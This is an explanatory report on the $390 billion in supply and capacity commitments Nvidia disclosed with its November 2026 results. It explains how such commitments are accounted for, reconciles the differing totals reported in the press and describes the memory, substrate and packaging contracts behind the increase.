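# Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments disclosed in November 2026

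## What Nvidia disclosed and how to read it

The American chip company Nvidia disclosed $390 billion in supply and capacity commitments with its quarterly results on November 17, 2026. These are promises to buy components from suppliers, or to reserve room in their factories, over the coming years. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, gives the previous figure as $279 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) mentions a larger figure, $540 billion, which covers commitments to both suppliers and customers.

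Nvidia is the buyer in these contracts. This is easy to misread because "commitment" in the AI business can also mean a customer's promise to buy chips or rent computing capacity. The German headline of Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* uses the word *Lieferverpflichtungen*, which ordinarily means obligations to deliver, as if Nvidia were the seller.

### The company and the quarter

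Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and do much of the computing needed to train and run AI models. It also sells the networking equipment and software that connect them, and complete cabinet-sized systems make up a growing share of its business. Nvidia owns no chip factories. Other companies make the processors and the memory that sits beside them, so Nvidia has to buy almost all of its hardware before it can sell it.

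For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, and the other $8.2 billion or so came from what the company calls edge computing, which includes personal computers and workstations. Nvidia also shipped the first systems of its new generation, Vera Rubin, which generated $20 billion in revenue, according to Shilov. Blackwood (2026) reports in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Vera Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

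Nvidia sorts its data center customers into two groups. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, accounted for $60.1 billion of revenue in the October quarter. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, which mainly rent out AI computing capacity, and from industrial and enterprise customers. The two groups are not fully separate. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, which covers the three months to July 26, Nvidia attributed part of the second group's growth to hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds, and moved one customer into the hyperscale group after that customer's business model changed. Nvidia does not list AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic as a separate group. These labs often use its chips in other companies' data centers.

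These were Nvidia's first results since the resignation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and longtime chief executive, which the company announced on November 12. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, presented them as interim chief executive, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report. The October quarter was therefore the third of fiscal 2027, although all of it fell in calendar 2026. Nvidia's tables of future payments also use fiscal years. In the July table, "remainder of 2027" means late July 2026 to the end of January 2027, and the column headed 2028 covers nearly all of calendar 2027. Reading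 these headings as calendar years would place the payments almost a year too late.

Fiscal 2027 also has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52, with the extra week in the final quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, 12% more than in the previous one. If that revenue is spread evenly over the 14 weeks, a normal 13-week quarter would bring in about $121 billion, which is growth of about 4%.

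### Five things that go by similar names

A hypothetical bicycle maker, standing in for Nvidia, buys its frames from a workshop. The workshop has just delivered 100 frames with a bill for $10,000, which the bicycle maker has not yet paid. That $10,000 is a liability because the frames have arrived and the bicycle maker already owes the money. It appears on the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes on a given date.

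The bicycle maker has also signed a contract to buy 500 more frames next year for $50,000, which is a purchase commitment. The contract may bind the buyer as firmly as the unpaid bill does, but neither side has done its part yet. Accountants treat the right to the frames and the duty to pay for them as canceling out, so they normally put neither on the balance sheet. Nvidia's $390 billion is this kind of commitment. According to Kerravala, Kress said on the November call that the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, so some of the goods won't be made for years.

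The workshop needs a new welding machine to make that many frames, so it asks the bicycle maker to pay $5,000 of the $50,000 in advance. Once the bicycle maker pays, the prepayment is one of its assets, because the workshop owes it $5,000 worth of frames. The bicycle maker still has $45,000 to pay on the contract.

A shop that sells the bicycles wants to rent larger premises, but the landlord doubts that it can keep up the rent. The bicycle maker promises to pay up to $20,000 if the shop defaults. This promise is a guarantee, and $20,000 is the most the maker would have to pay under it. Adding that to the $45,000 would mix a payment the maker will probably never make with one it almost certainly will.

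The same shop then orders 300 bicycles for $90,000. This is a customer commitment, the only one of the five that promises money to the bicycle maker. It gives the bicycle maker a good reason to have ordered frames, but if the shop backs out, the workshop can still demand its $45,000 under the frame contract.

Nvidia reports its commitments, prepayments and liabilities separately. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an unofficial summary of the company's quarterly report from a year earlier, lists $50.3 billion in supply and capacity commitments, $3.5 billion in prepaid supply agreements, and a $2.77 billion liability for purchases beyond what Nvidia expected to need. The liability was about 5.5% of the commitments, so most of what the company had promised to spend did not appear on its balance sheet.

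### One memory contract from signature to sale

Suppose Nvidia agrees to buy $10 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. The supplier wants $2 billion in advance and will deliver the chips in two equal batches, each of which uses up half of the prepayment. The table follows this contract through the accounts, in billions of dollars. "Commitment" here means money that Nvidia still has to pay for chips it has not received.

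| Event | Commitment | Prepayment | Inventory | Owed to supplier | Cash paid so far | Cost of revenue so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia signs the contract | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia pays the advance | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First batch arrives | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nvidia pays the bill | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Nvidia sells systems containing the first batch | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
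| Second batch arrives; Nvidia pays for it and sells it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Signing the contract doesn't change Nvidia's balance sheet, even though it commits the company to spending $10 billion. When Nvidia makes the prepayment, $2 billion of cash becomes a claim on the supplier. When the first batch of chips arrives, it enters inventory at its full cost of $5 billion. The prepayment covers $1 billion of that, and the remaining $4 billion is a liability until Nvidia pays the bill.

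The memory affects profit only when Nvidia sells the finished system. Nvidia then records the system's price as revenue and moves the cost of the memory from inventory to cost of revenue, an expense it subtracts from revenue. If the customer hasn't paid yet, Nvidia records the amount owed as a receivable. In July, receivables were $63.1 billion. Inventory was $31.6 billion, up from $25.8 billion three months earlier, and Nvidia attributed the inventory increase to its preparations for Vera Rubin.

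New contracts therefore raise the commitment figure, while deliveries and prepayments lower it. A fall can mean that suppliers have delivered on time. A rise between two dates, such as the one from July to October, is net of deliveries and prepayments made in that period, so Nvidia may well have signed more in new contracts than the difference suggests. Nvidia did not explain in its August commentary whether it deducts prepayments from the total, as the table does.

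Nvidia's cost of revenue in the October quarter was about $29 billion, calculated from its revenue and its gross margin of 74.8% (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold). The $390 billion equals more than 13 quarters of costs at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow, so it should use the purchases faster than that.

Nvidia may also have to record a loss on the contract before the chips arrive. If it comes to expect that it cannot use the second batch, or can sell it only at a loss, US accounting rules require it to record the expected loss on the firm purchase commitment straight away. The $2.77 billion liability of October 2025 arose from purchase obligations of this sort.

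### Where the figures appear and what the rules require

Nvidia publishes its results in stages. On results day, it issues a press release with the main figures and a forecast, and a longer commentary by the chief financial officer. The August 2026 commentary, which covered the quarter that ended in July, contained the tables of commitments by year, the guarantees and the explanation of what had changed. Nvidia files both documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as attachments to a short notice called Form 8-K.

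The press release and the commentary have a weaker legal status than the reports that follow. In its notice of November 2025, Nvidia (2025) specified that they were "furnished" and not "filed". Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents if they relied on those statements when they traded. It does not cover furnished documents, but the general rules against securities fraud still do.

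The filed documents are Form 10-Q, which covers each of the first three quarters, and Form 10-K, which covers the full year. Both contain complete financial statements with notes, where companies usually disclose purchase obligations and guarantees. An independent auditor fully audits the annual statements but gives the quarterly ones only a limited review. Nvidia normally files its 10-Q on the day it announces results. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this time the company said the filing would follow in "the coming weeks". SEC rules give a company of Nvidia's size 40 days from the end of the quarter to file, so the deadline was December 4. Investors therefore first saw the $390 billion in a furnished document, and the first full audit to cover commitments of this size will be the one for fiscal 2027.

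Two sets of rules govern what Nvidia must disclose about its purchases. Topic 440 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's US accounting standards covers contracts that the buyer cannot realistically cancel, that have more than a year to run, and that the parties negotiated as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods. For these contracts, the company must describe the nature and term of the obligation and give the fixed amount, in total and for each of the next five years, where it can determine them. An ordinary order from an existing factory can fall outside this definition. The SEC's broader rules require management to discuss the company's material cash requirements from known contracts in the annual report, and any material changes in the quarterly reports. Neither set of rules requires a table of suppliers, prices or quantities, so readers have to estimate how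 many chips the dollars represent.

Under Topic 460, a company that gives a guarantee generally has to record a liability for the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an outsider would charge to take on the same risk. This is usually far less than the sum guaranteed. The company must also disclose what would trigger payment and the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover from collateral or other parties. This is why Nvidia's commentary uses the phrase "maximum gross exposure".

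Topic 606 requires a company to disclose the value of contracted sales it has yet to fulfill, but lets the company leave out contracts expected to last a year or less. A chip company can therefore have a very large volume of short-term orders that do not appear in its accounts, while its own commitments to suppliers are listed in a table.

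## What the $390 billion contains and how much it rose

The $390 billion almost certainly covers only what Nvidia has promised to pay for components and factory capacity. Those commitments were $279 billion on July 26, 2026, so they rose by $111 billion, or about 40%, in three months. The $390 billion could instead be Nvidia's total commitments, which also include rented computing, buildings, investments and equipment. That total was $366 billion in July, so the rise would be only $24 billion, or about 7%.

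### Which line the figure belongs to

secwatch.observer compares the $390 billion with $279 billion, which is exactly July's supply line. Scott (2026), in *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis Through 2027*, also puts the rise at $111 billion and uses the term "supply commitments", as does Schilling's German headline. All of this is second-hand, and secwatch.observer's automated summary carries a warning to check the filing before relying on any specific claim.

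The most likely mistake is to compare October's grand total with July's supply commitments. Supply commitments rose by $160 billion between April and July, from $119 billion to $279 billion, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* put the rise at nearly $250 billion. That figure seems to come from a similar mistake, because July's grand total minus April's supply commitments is $247 billion.

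Nvidia's own wording makes the same mistake less likely in November. In its August commentary, Nvidia wrote, "Our commitments increased from $119 billion last quarter to $279 billion", using "commitments" to mean only the supply line. Updated for November, that sentence would show an increase from $279 billion to $390 billion, the same figures that secwatch.observer gives.

Alongside its results, Nvidia announced expanded commitments with six manufacturing partners: Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and TSMC. They cover wafers, advanced packaging (joining processor and memory chips into one unit), contract manufacturing and substrates (the small boards on which chips sit). This also suggests, though more weakly, that the supply line is growing fast. Some of these agreements may date from after October 25, however, in which case the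 $390 billion would not include them.

On the less likely reading, with every other line unchanged since July, supply commitments would have been about $303 billion in October.

Scott's word "stockpile" doesn't fit either reading, because a stockpile is inventory, and Nvidia had only $31.6 billion of inventory in July. Nvidia named memory as the main reason for the jump in the July quarter, but the $390 billion isn't all for memory.

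### The July table by category and year

Only the new total is available for October, so the breakdown below, by fiscal year, is Nvidia's for July 26, in billions of dollars.

| Category | Total | Rest of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 279 | 92 | 87 | 88 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cloud service agreements | 29 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
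| Nvidia's own data center leases, not yet started | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Equity investments | 25 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital expenditures | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total future commitments | 366 | 120 | 100 | 98 | 16 | 10 | 22 |
| AI cloud agreements | 36 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Data center leases for third parties, not yet started | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Additional commitments | 56 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 26 |

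Supply and capacity made up 76% of the $366 billion. Another category, cloud service agreements, covers computing that Nvidia rents from cloud companies, including some that buy its chips. Nvidia uses this computing to design and test chips, and to develop its open AI models and its software for self-driving vehicles. These agreements were worth $26.0 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of Nvidia's commentary hosted by Boardroom Alpha, so they have grown more slowly than the supply and capacity commitments.

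The $25 billion of leases is for buildings that Nvidia will use itself. The table includes only leases that have not started, because a lease goes onto the balance sheet as a liability once the tenant can use the building. Terms run up to 20 years and the last of these leases begins in fiscal 2033, so $20 billion of the $25 billion is in the final column.

The $25 billion in equity investments consists of promises to buy shares in AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private firms. The promises are conditional, so Nvidia may never pay some of that money. Of the total, $18 billion was due within about six months. The $8 billion in capital expenditures is for Nvidia's own buildings and equipment. That is small for a company of its size because its suppliers own the factories.

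Nvidia lists the $56 billion of additional commitments in a separate table. They consist of agreements with AI clouds and of leases that Nvidia has signed but expects to hand over to other companies. Guarantees, which came to at most $108.5 billion, are also separate and have no breakdown by year.

Of the $279 billion in supply commitments in July's table, $267 billion was due by the end of January 2029. Only $12 billion was due later, including some payments after 2030. Kress said on the November call that supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. That would have been true in July too, so it gives little indication of when the new $111 billion is due.

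The payments are also uneven within that period. They average about $3.4 billion a week over the remaining 27 weeks of fiscal 2027, for a total of $92 billion, then about $1.7 billion a week in fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2029, and almost nothing after that. Ordinary purchase orders usually decrease further into the future. This pattern looks more like a set of multi-year contracts that end at around the same time, plus short-term orders in the first six months.

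The columns are not forecasts of what Nvidia will buy. Its cost of revenue was about $29 billion in the October quarter. For the January quarter, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, lists revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71% to 72%. That implies costs of about $37 billion, which brings the total for the two quarters to $66 billion. This is $26 billion less than the $92 billion due in that time. Part of the gap is probably timing, since Nvidia needs components well before it sells the finished systems and was preparing for a larger fiscal 2028. Payments to reserve capacity may also account for some of it.

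For the following year, Nvidia's July commitments were instead smaller than its expected costs. Kerravala reports that management now expects growth of roughly 75% in fiscal 2028. If that applies to total revenue and the gross margin stays at the level forecast for January, Nvidia would have costs of about $210 billion that year. In July it had committed to $87 billion, or roughly two-fifths of that. Nvidia evidently signed many of the additional contracts it would need in the months that followed.

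### From $50 billion to $390 billion in a year

The table below shows the supply line over four quarters. The last column divides each balance by the cost of revenue in the quarter just ended, to separate growth in the commitments from growth in the business. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Date | Supply and capacity commitments | Change over the quarter | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Quarters of cost covered |
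|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | +44.9 | about 17 | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | +24 | 20.5 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | +160 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | +111 | 29.2 | 13.4 |

The balance is nearly eight times what it was a year earlier, while quarterly revenue has doubled. The figure in the last column has quadrupled from about 3, where it would have stayed if commitments had grown only as fast as sales. Most of the growth therefore comes from Nvidia ordering further ahead, or in larger amounts relative to current sales, than it used to. About half of the year's increase came in the July quarter, and the October quarter's increase was smaller, both in dollars and as a percentage.

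These figures can be compared only if Nvidia counted the same things each time. The October 2025 figure excludes inventory. The commentary hosted by Boardroom Alpha lists $19.8 billion of inventory separately from $50.3 billion of "total supply-related commitments". The quarterly report for the same date describes the same $50.3 billion as supply and capacity commitments, so the different label does not indicate a change in what was counted.

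The January figure is a little less certain. If the $95.2 billion included the $21.4 billion of inventory Nvidia then held, commitments alone would have been about $74 billion, and the rise to April would have been $45 billion instead of $24 billion. That is unlikely, because a post on longform.social quotes analysts at the research firm Bernstein on "supply commitments approaching $100 billion" and gives the inventory separately. The estimate of $17 billion for January's cost of revenue is based on the same post's figure for inventory, about 115 days of sales measured at cost.

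Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) reports a "total supply" for April that includes inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments. January's $95.2 billion excludes inventory, so comparing it with the $145 billion gives a rise of 52%, about twice the actual increase. Without inventory, the rise was 25%. With inventory included at both dates, the total rose 24%, from about $117 billion to $145 billion.

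Nvidia left open in August whether it subtracts prepayments from its commitments, but April's wider total of $145 billion offers some evidence. Commitments of $119 billion and inventory of $25.8 billion add up to $144.8 billion, which accounts for the whole total after rounding. Prepayments for supply were $3.5 billion in October 2025, and adding a similar amount would have brought the total to more than $148 billion. So if the total includes prepayments, they are probably inside the $119 billion. In that case, Nvidia counts a contract at its full value until the goods arrive, even when it has paid part of the price, and it still has to pay somewhat less cash than the headline figure. This is an inference from rounded numbers for a single quarter, and Nvidia may since have changed its method.

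### How much Nvidia newly signed

Because the rise of $111 billion is net of deliveries, Nvidia must have signed more than that in new contracts. A roll-forward, the accountant's term for a calculation that leads from one balance to the next, gives an idea of how much more:

closing balance = opening balance − purchases received + new contracts

The value of new contracts equals the rise in the balance plus the purchases received. Nvidia does not publish those purchases, but they can be estimated from its accounts. What it receives in a quarter is either used in systems it sells, and counted in cost of revenue, or added to inventory, so purchases roughly equal cost of revenue plus the increase in inventory.

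In the July quarter, cost of revenue was $24.1 billion and inventory rose by $5.8 billion, so Nvidia received about $30 billion of goods. Commitments rose by $160 billion even after those deliveries, so new contracts came to about $190 billion.

Estimating new contracts in the October quarter requires an assumption about inventory or deliveries. If inventory didn't change, Nvidia received about $29 billion of goods, and new contracts were about $140 billion. If suppliers instead delivered the $92 billion in July's table evenly over the 27 weeks, about $44 billion arrived during the quarter's 13 weeks. New contracts would then be about $155 billion, and inventory would have grown by about $15 billion, which is a lot for one quarter but possible in the middle of a product launch.

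| Quarter ending | Opening balance | Purchases received | New contracts | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 50.3 | about 19 | about 63 | 95.2 |
| April 2026 | 95.2 | about 25 | about 49 | 119 |
| July 2026 | 119 | about 30 | about 190 | 279 |
| October 2026 | 279 | 29 to 44 | 140 to 155 | 390 |

Over the year, Nvidia took delivery of more than $100 billion of goods and signed contracts for roughly $440 billion to $460 billion. In October, 36% to 40% of the outstanding $390 billion came from contracts less than three months old.

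These are rough numbers. Cost of revenue includes items that no supplier delivers, such as warranty repairs and the pay of Nvidia's own operations staff, so purchases may have been lower. Payments to reserve capacity may go through neither cost of revenue nor inventory in the quarter when Nvidia makes them, in which case purchases would have been higher. The "new contracts" figure also includes every other change in the balance. Canceled orders reduce it, and price increases that contracts allow suppliers to make raise it even if Nvidia orders no more chips. Those increases could matter a good deal while memory prices are rising.

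New contracts still exceeded the net rise. That would be false only if Nvidia had received nothing from its suppliers for three months, and it shipped $115.8 billion of products in that time.

If supply commitments are about $303 billion, which is the less likely reading of the $390 billion, the same method gives new contracts of $53 billion to $68 billion. Nvidia would then have slowed its ordering sharply after July. On the more likely reading, its ordering slowed only moderately, from about $190 billion to perhaps $150 billion.

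In July, Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2028 were about $124 billion less than the costs implied by its growth forecast. The new contracts are estimated to be of similar size, so most of them could be for deliveries in calendar 2027, a few months to a year away, rather than at the end of the decade. Only a breakdown by year can settle this. The timing matters because Nvidia can already see part of the demand behind short-term commitments, but not the demand behind long-term ones.

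The balance could easily fall in the January quarter. Nvidia has about $37 billion of costs to cover, so it would have to sign about that much in new contracts to keep the balance at $390 billion, and more if inventory grows.

### Why other totals are in circulation

Reports have put Nvidia's commitments at $366 billion, $390 billion, $530 billion and $540 billion. The totals differ because they include different sets of commitments at two different dates. The table builds the July totals one step at a time. The last column does the same for October, assuming that only the supply line changed. Only the first number in that column is a reported figure.

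| Running total, in billions of dollars | July 2026 | October 2026, other lines unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | 279 | 390 |
| Plus cloud services, own leases, equity and capital expenditures (87) | 366 | 477 |
| Plus additional commitments (56) | 422 | 533 |
| Plus guarantees (108.5) | 530.5 | 641.5 |

The $530 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline matches the July total. "Financial guarantees" is the wrong name for it, because only about a fifth is guarantees and more than half is ordinary purchasing. The total also includes $105 billion of guarantees that Nvidia signed in August, after the balance date of July 26. Without them, the total on that date would have been about $425 billion.

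The $540 billion that Shilov reports for October is harder to break down. His description, "total commitments to suppliers and customers", does not match any single table of Nvidia's. The closest fit is the third line, $533 billion, which would need the other categories to have grown by only $7 billion in three months and leaves out the guarantees. Alternatively, the figure could combine the supply line with only what Nvidia has promised on behalf of customers, namely the additional commitments and the guarantees. With those promises at their July values, the total is $554.5 billion, so they would have had to shrink by about $15 billion. That could have happened if Nvidia had already handed over some of the leases, for example, but the first explanation requires a smaller change.

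If it is correct, the $530 billion total after the July results and the $540 billion total in November are not comparable, because only the first includes guarantees, and comparing them understates the increase. Without guarantees, the total rose from $422 billion to $540 billion, an increase of $118 billion, or 28%, and nearly all of that came from suppliers.

The $540 billion total modestly favors the supply reading of the $390 billion, which needs the smallest adjustment to match it. If the $390 billion were instead the grand total of the main table, adding the additional commitments would give $446 billion, far below $540 billion, and adding the guarantees as well would give $554.5 billion, which is too high. Neither mismatch rules out the grand-total reading, because these amounts may have changed since July.

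Broader totals of Nvidia's commitments include more money that it may never have to pay. Nvidia will owe most of the supply commitments as the goods arrive, but it expects other companies to take over the $20 billion of third-party leases, and it will pay on the guarantees only if tenants default. The leases and guarantees together made up $128.5 billion, or 24%, of the $530.5 billion. The equity investments also depend on conditions. Adding up all these items is useful for finding the most Nvidia could have to pay if everything it has promised came due, but the sum is a poor measure of what the company is buying.

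Even the widest total excludes invoices for goods that have already arrived and the $25 billion of bonds that Nvidia issued in the July quarter, because those are liabilities already on the balance sheet. It also excludes the $227.3 billion that the board has authorized for share buybacks, which was reported in the same results, because Nvidia can stop buying whenever it likes.

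## What Nvidia is buying and why so far ahead

Nvidia is buying mainly memory, along with processor wafers, substrates, packaging, testing and assembly. It commits years ahead because its suppliers are at full capacity, and the expansions it is now paying for will not reach full output until 2028 or 2029.

### From wafer to rack

An AI system begins as silicon wafers, thin discs on which TSMC makes many processors at once. Vera Rubin systems use two generations of TSMC's manufacturing technology, called 5 nm and 3 nm, according to Nvidia's announcement of its November supplier agreements.

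The memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and includes both HBM and low-power memory, a type that phones and laptops also use. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, and each Vera processor, the general-purpose chip that works alongside the GPUs, carries up to 1.5 terabytes of low-power memory. A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors therefore holds about 21 terabytes of HBM and up to 54 terabytes of low-power memory. So Nvidia competes for memory with phone and laptop makers as well as with other AI chip companies.

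Next, a packaging company joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the GPU and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer is mounted on a substrate, which spreads the connections out far enough for an ordinary circuit board. Kinsus, Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics all make substrates. Test companies such as King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) check the chips. Testing matters more in this kind of package because one faulty part can ruin everything attached to it. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the boards and racks.

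A shortage at any one step limits the number of finished systems. If Nvidia had memory for 100 racks but substrates for only 70, it could ship 70 and would have memory for 30 left over. It therefore has to secure every step at once, including the supply of cheap parts, because a shortage of even one can delay an expensive system.

On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, from data center power to memory and wafers. Huang declined, saying "our entire supply chain is challenged". Nvidia's actions suggest where some of the shortages are. Memory has become so expensive that Nvidia lowered its profit margin forecast, and the company is paying substrate and packaging suppliers to expand. There is less evidence of shortages in wafers and final assembly. Nvidia's November announcement listed TSMC and Foxconn among the partners expanding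 capacity, but gave no amounts or dates for them.

A new memory factory usually takes two years or more from the start of construction to volume production. Adding machines to an existing building is faster, and a supplier can also increase output without new machines by raising its yield, the share of chips that work. Huang expected some of both, with capacity arriving gradually through 2027.

### What is known about the memory contracts

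Nvidia gave memory as the main reason for July's jump in supply commitments but did not name the suppliers or give an amount. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the new memory purchases, including a supply pact with SK hynix, at up to $160 billion, which equals the entire net increase in supply commitments. Some of that increase was probably for other components, but new contracts that quarter totaled an estimated $190 billion or so, so memory alone could also have exceeded $160 billion.

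In *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, 정 (2026) of the Korean news agency Yonhap writes that long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron "appear" to be the cause of the increase. On the August call, Nvidia confirmed only that it had close relationships with all three and was working with them to add capacity.

Neither report gives the length, volume, price or prepayment terms of these contracts. In the July payment schedule, almost all of the $279 billion was due by January 2029. If memory makes up most of that sum, the main contracts probably run for about two and a half years.

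It is harder to tell from the schedule how prices were set. Scheduled payments are nearly the same in fiscal 2028 and 2029, which could mean that Nvidia agreed to buy a fixed number of chips each year at a fixed price, or to spend a minimum amount. It might also have agreed on quantities with prices to be set later, and filled in the table using current prices.

Nvidia may not have locked in low prices for most of its memory before the summer. It already had $119 billion of supply commitments in April, yet by August memory prices had risen more than it expected and it had to cut its margin forecast. Either those commitments covered too little of the memory it needed, or their prices could move with the market.

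### Four ways to reserve supply

Reports on Nvidia's suppliers use "commitment" for several kinds of contract that divide the risk differently. In a fixed-price purchase, the buyer agrees to a quantity and a price. A volume reservation sets aside factory capacity for the buyer, usually for a fee, but can leave the price open. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it does not take delivery. With funded capacity, the buyer helps pay for a factory or its machines in return for some of the output, and often gets the money back as a discount on later purchases.

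Suppose a buyer expects to need 1 million chips next year, and the current price is $100 each. The table shows what the buyer would pay in total, in millions of dollars, if chips became scarce or demand fell. The terms are invented for illustration.

| Contract | Price rises to $150; buyer needs 1 million | Price falls to $70; buyer needs 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price purchase of 1 million at $100 | 100 | 100 |
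| Volume reservation: $10 million fee, then the market price | 160 | 52 |
| Take-or-pay: $100 each, minimum 800,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Funded capacity: $30 million in advance, credited at $30 a chip against the market price | 150 | 54 |

All four contracts get the buyer its chips in a shortage, but in this example only the fixed-price and take-or-pay contracts also protect it from the higher price. Those two contracts cost the most when demand falls. The buyer with funded capacity loses $12 million in the second case because it never uses the credit on 400,000 chips.

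Contracts often combine these features. For example, a memory maker might ask for both money toward a new production line and a take-or-pay minimum. It isn't known which of these terms Nvidia's memory contracts contain. On the August call, Nvidia used the phrase "take-or-pay" to describe its promises to pay AI clouds for computing capacity, not its component supply contracts.

### The October and November agreements

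Nvidia has disclosed more about its agreements for substrates and packaging. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the October agreements as billion-dollar deals with six suppliers. The deals also cover optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between chips over fiber. Nvidia's November announcement lists the six suppliers as Amkor, Ibiden, KYEC, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, SPIL and Unimicron, and adds new or amended agreements with Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and SPIL.

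| Supplier | What it provides | Terms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor | Advanced packaging in Arizona and South Korea | Nearly $3 billion under agreements announced in July and October, including prepayments | Multiyear |
| SPIL | Advanced packaging in Taiwan | "Multibillion-dollar" funding from Nvidia for new lines; more capacity dedicated to Nvidia | By mid-2029 |
| Kinsus | Substrates in Taiwan | Dedicated capacity to grow to more than 3.5 times its current level | Production from the second half of 2027; added capacity targeted for the third quarter of 2028 |
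| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates in South Korea | Amendment to an existing agreement, to improve existing factories | Multiyear |
| Ibiden and Unimicron | Substrates | Part of the October deals | 2027 to 2028 |
| KYEC | Testing | Part of the October deals | 2027 to 2028 |

Nvidia says capacity at Kinsus will expand "by more than 3.5x over current levels". Read literally, that could mean an increase to 4.5 times the current level, but the table uses the lower reading of 3.5 times.

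Under the Amkor and SPIL agreements, Nvidia provides money early and the suppliers build production lines to serve Nvidia. The Kinsus agreement reserves capacity for Nvidia, but the announcement does not specify who pays for the expansion. The Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreement is closer to an ordinary supply contract, with changes to help existing factories produce more.

The Amkor agreements come to less than 1% of the $390 billion, and even several deals of that size would add only a few percent. Such deals matter because Nvidia could make little use of the memory it is buying without enough packaging capacity to attach it to processors.

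Nvidia has to commit so early because its suppliers need years to add capacity. Kinsus will need almost two years to bring in all its added capacity, even though it is expanding at an existing site. SPIL's expansion will take more than two and a half years. Kerravala reports that Nvidia plans Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another generation, Feynman, for 2028, so it expects to have moved on from Vera Rubin by mid-2029. Nvidia is therefore paying for packaging lines before the chips that will use them are on sale. Such lines can often serve more than one generation, and Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, expects the factories in Arizona and South Korea to do so. HBM is less flexible, because each generation of GPU is designed around a particular type.

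### More chips or more expensive chips

A rise in the dollar value of Nvidia's commitments doesn't necessarily mean that it will receive more components. Suppose Nvidia has agreed to buy 100 million units of memory at $100 each, a commitment of $10 billion, and three months later the commitment is $16 billion. Any of the following could have happened.

| What changed | Units | Price per unit | Commitment |
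|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | $100 | $10 billion |
| Only the quantity | 160 million | $100 | $16 billion |
| Only the price | 100 million | $160 | $16 billion |
| Both | 128 million | $125 | $16 billion |

The increase is 60% in each case, but the extra memory ranges from none to 60 million units. Nvidia publishes only the equivalent of the last column.

Most of the year's increase, from $50.3 billion to $390 billion, must reflect a larger quantity of goods, including goods for delivery further in the future. If price alone explained the increase, Nvidia's components would have become almost eight times as expensive on average, and its gross margin would have collapsed if it were paying anything like that. For price alone to explain the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion, components would have had to become 2.3 times as expensive on average in three months.

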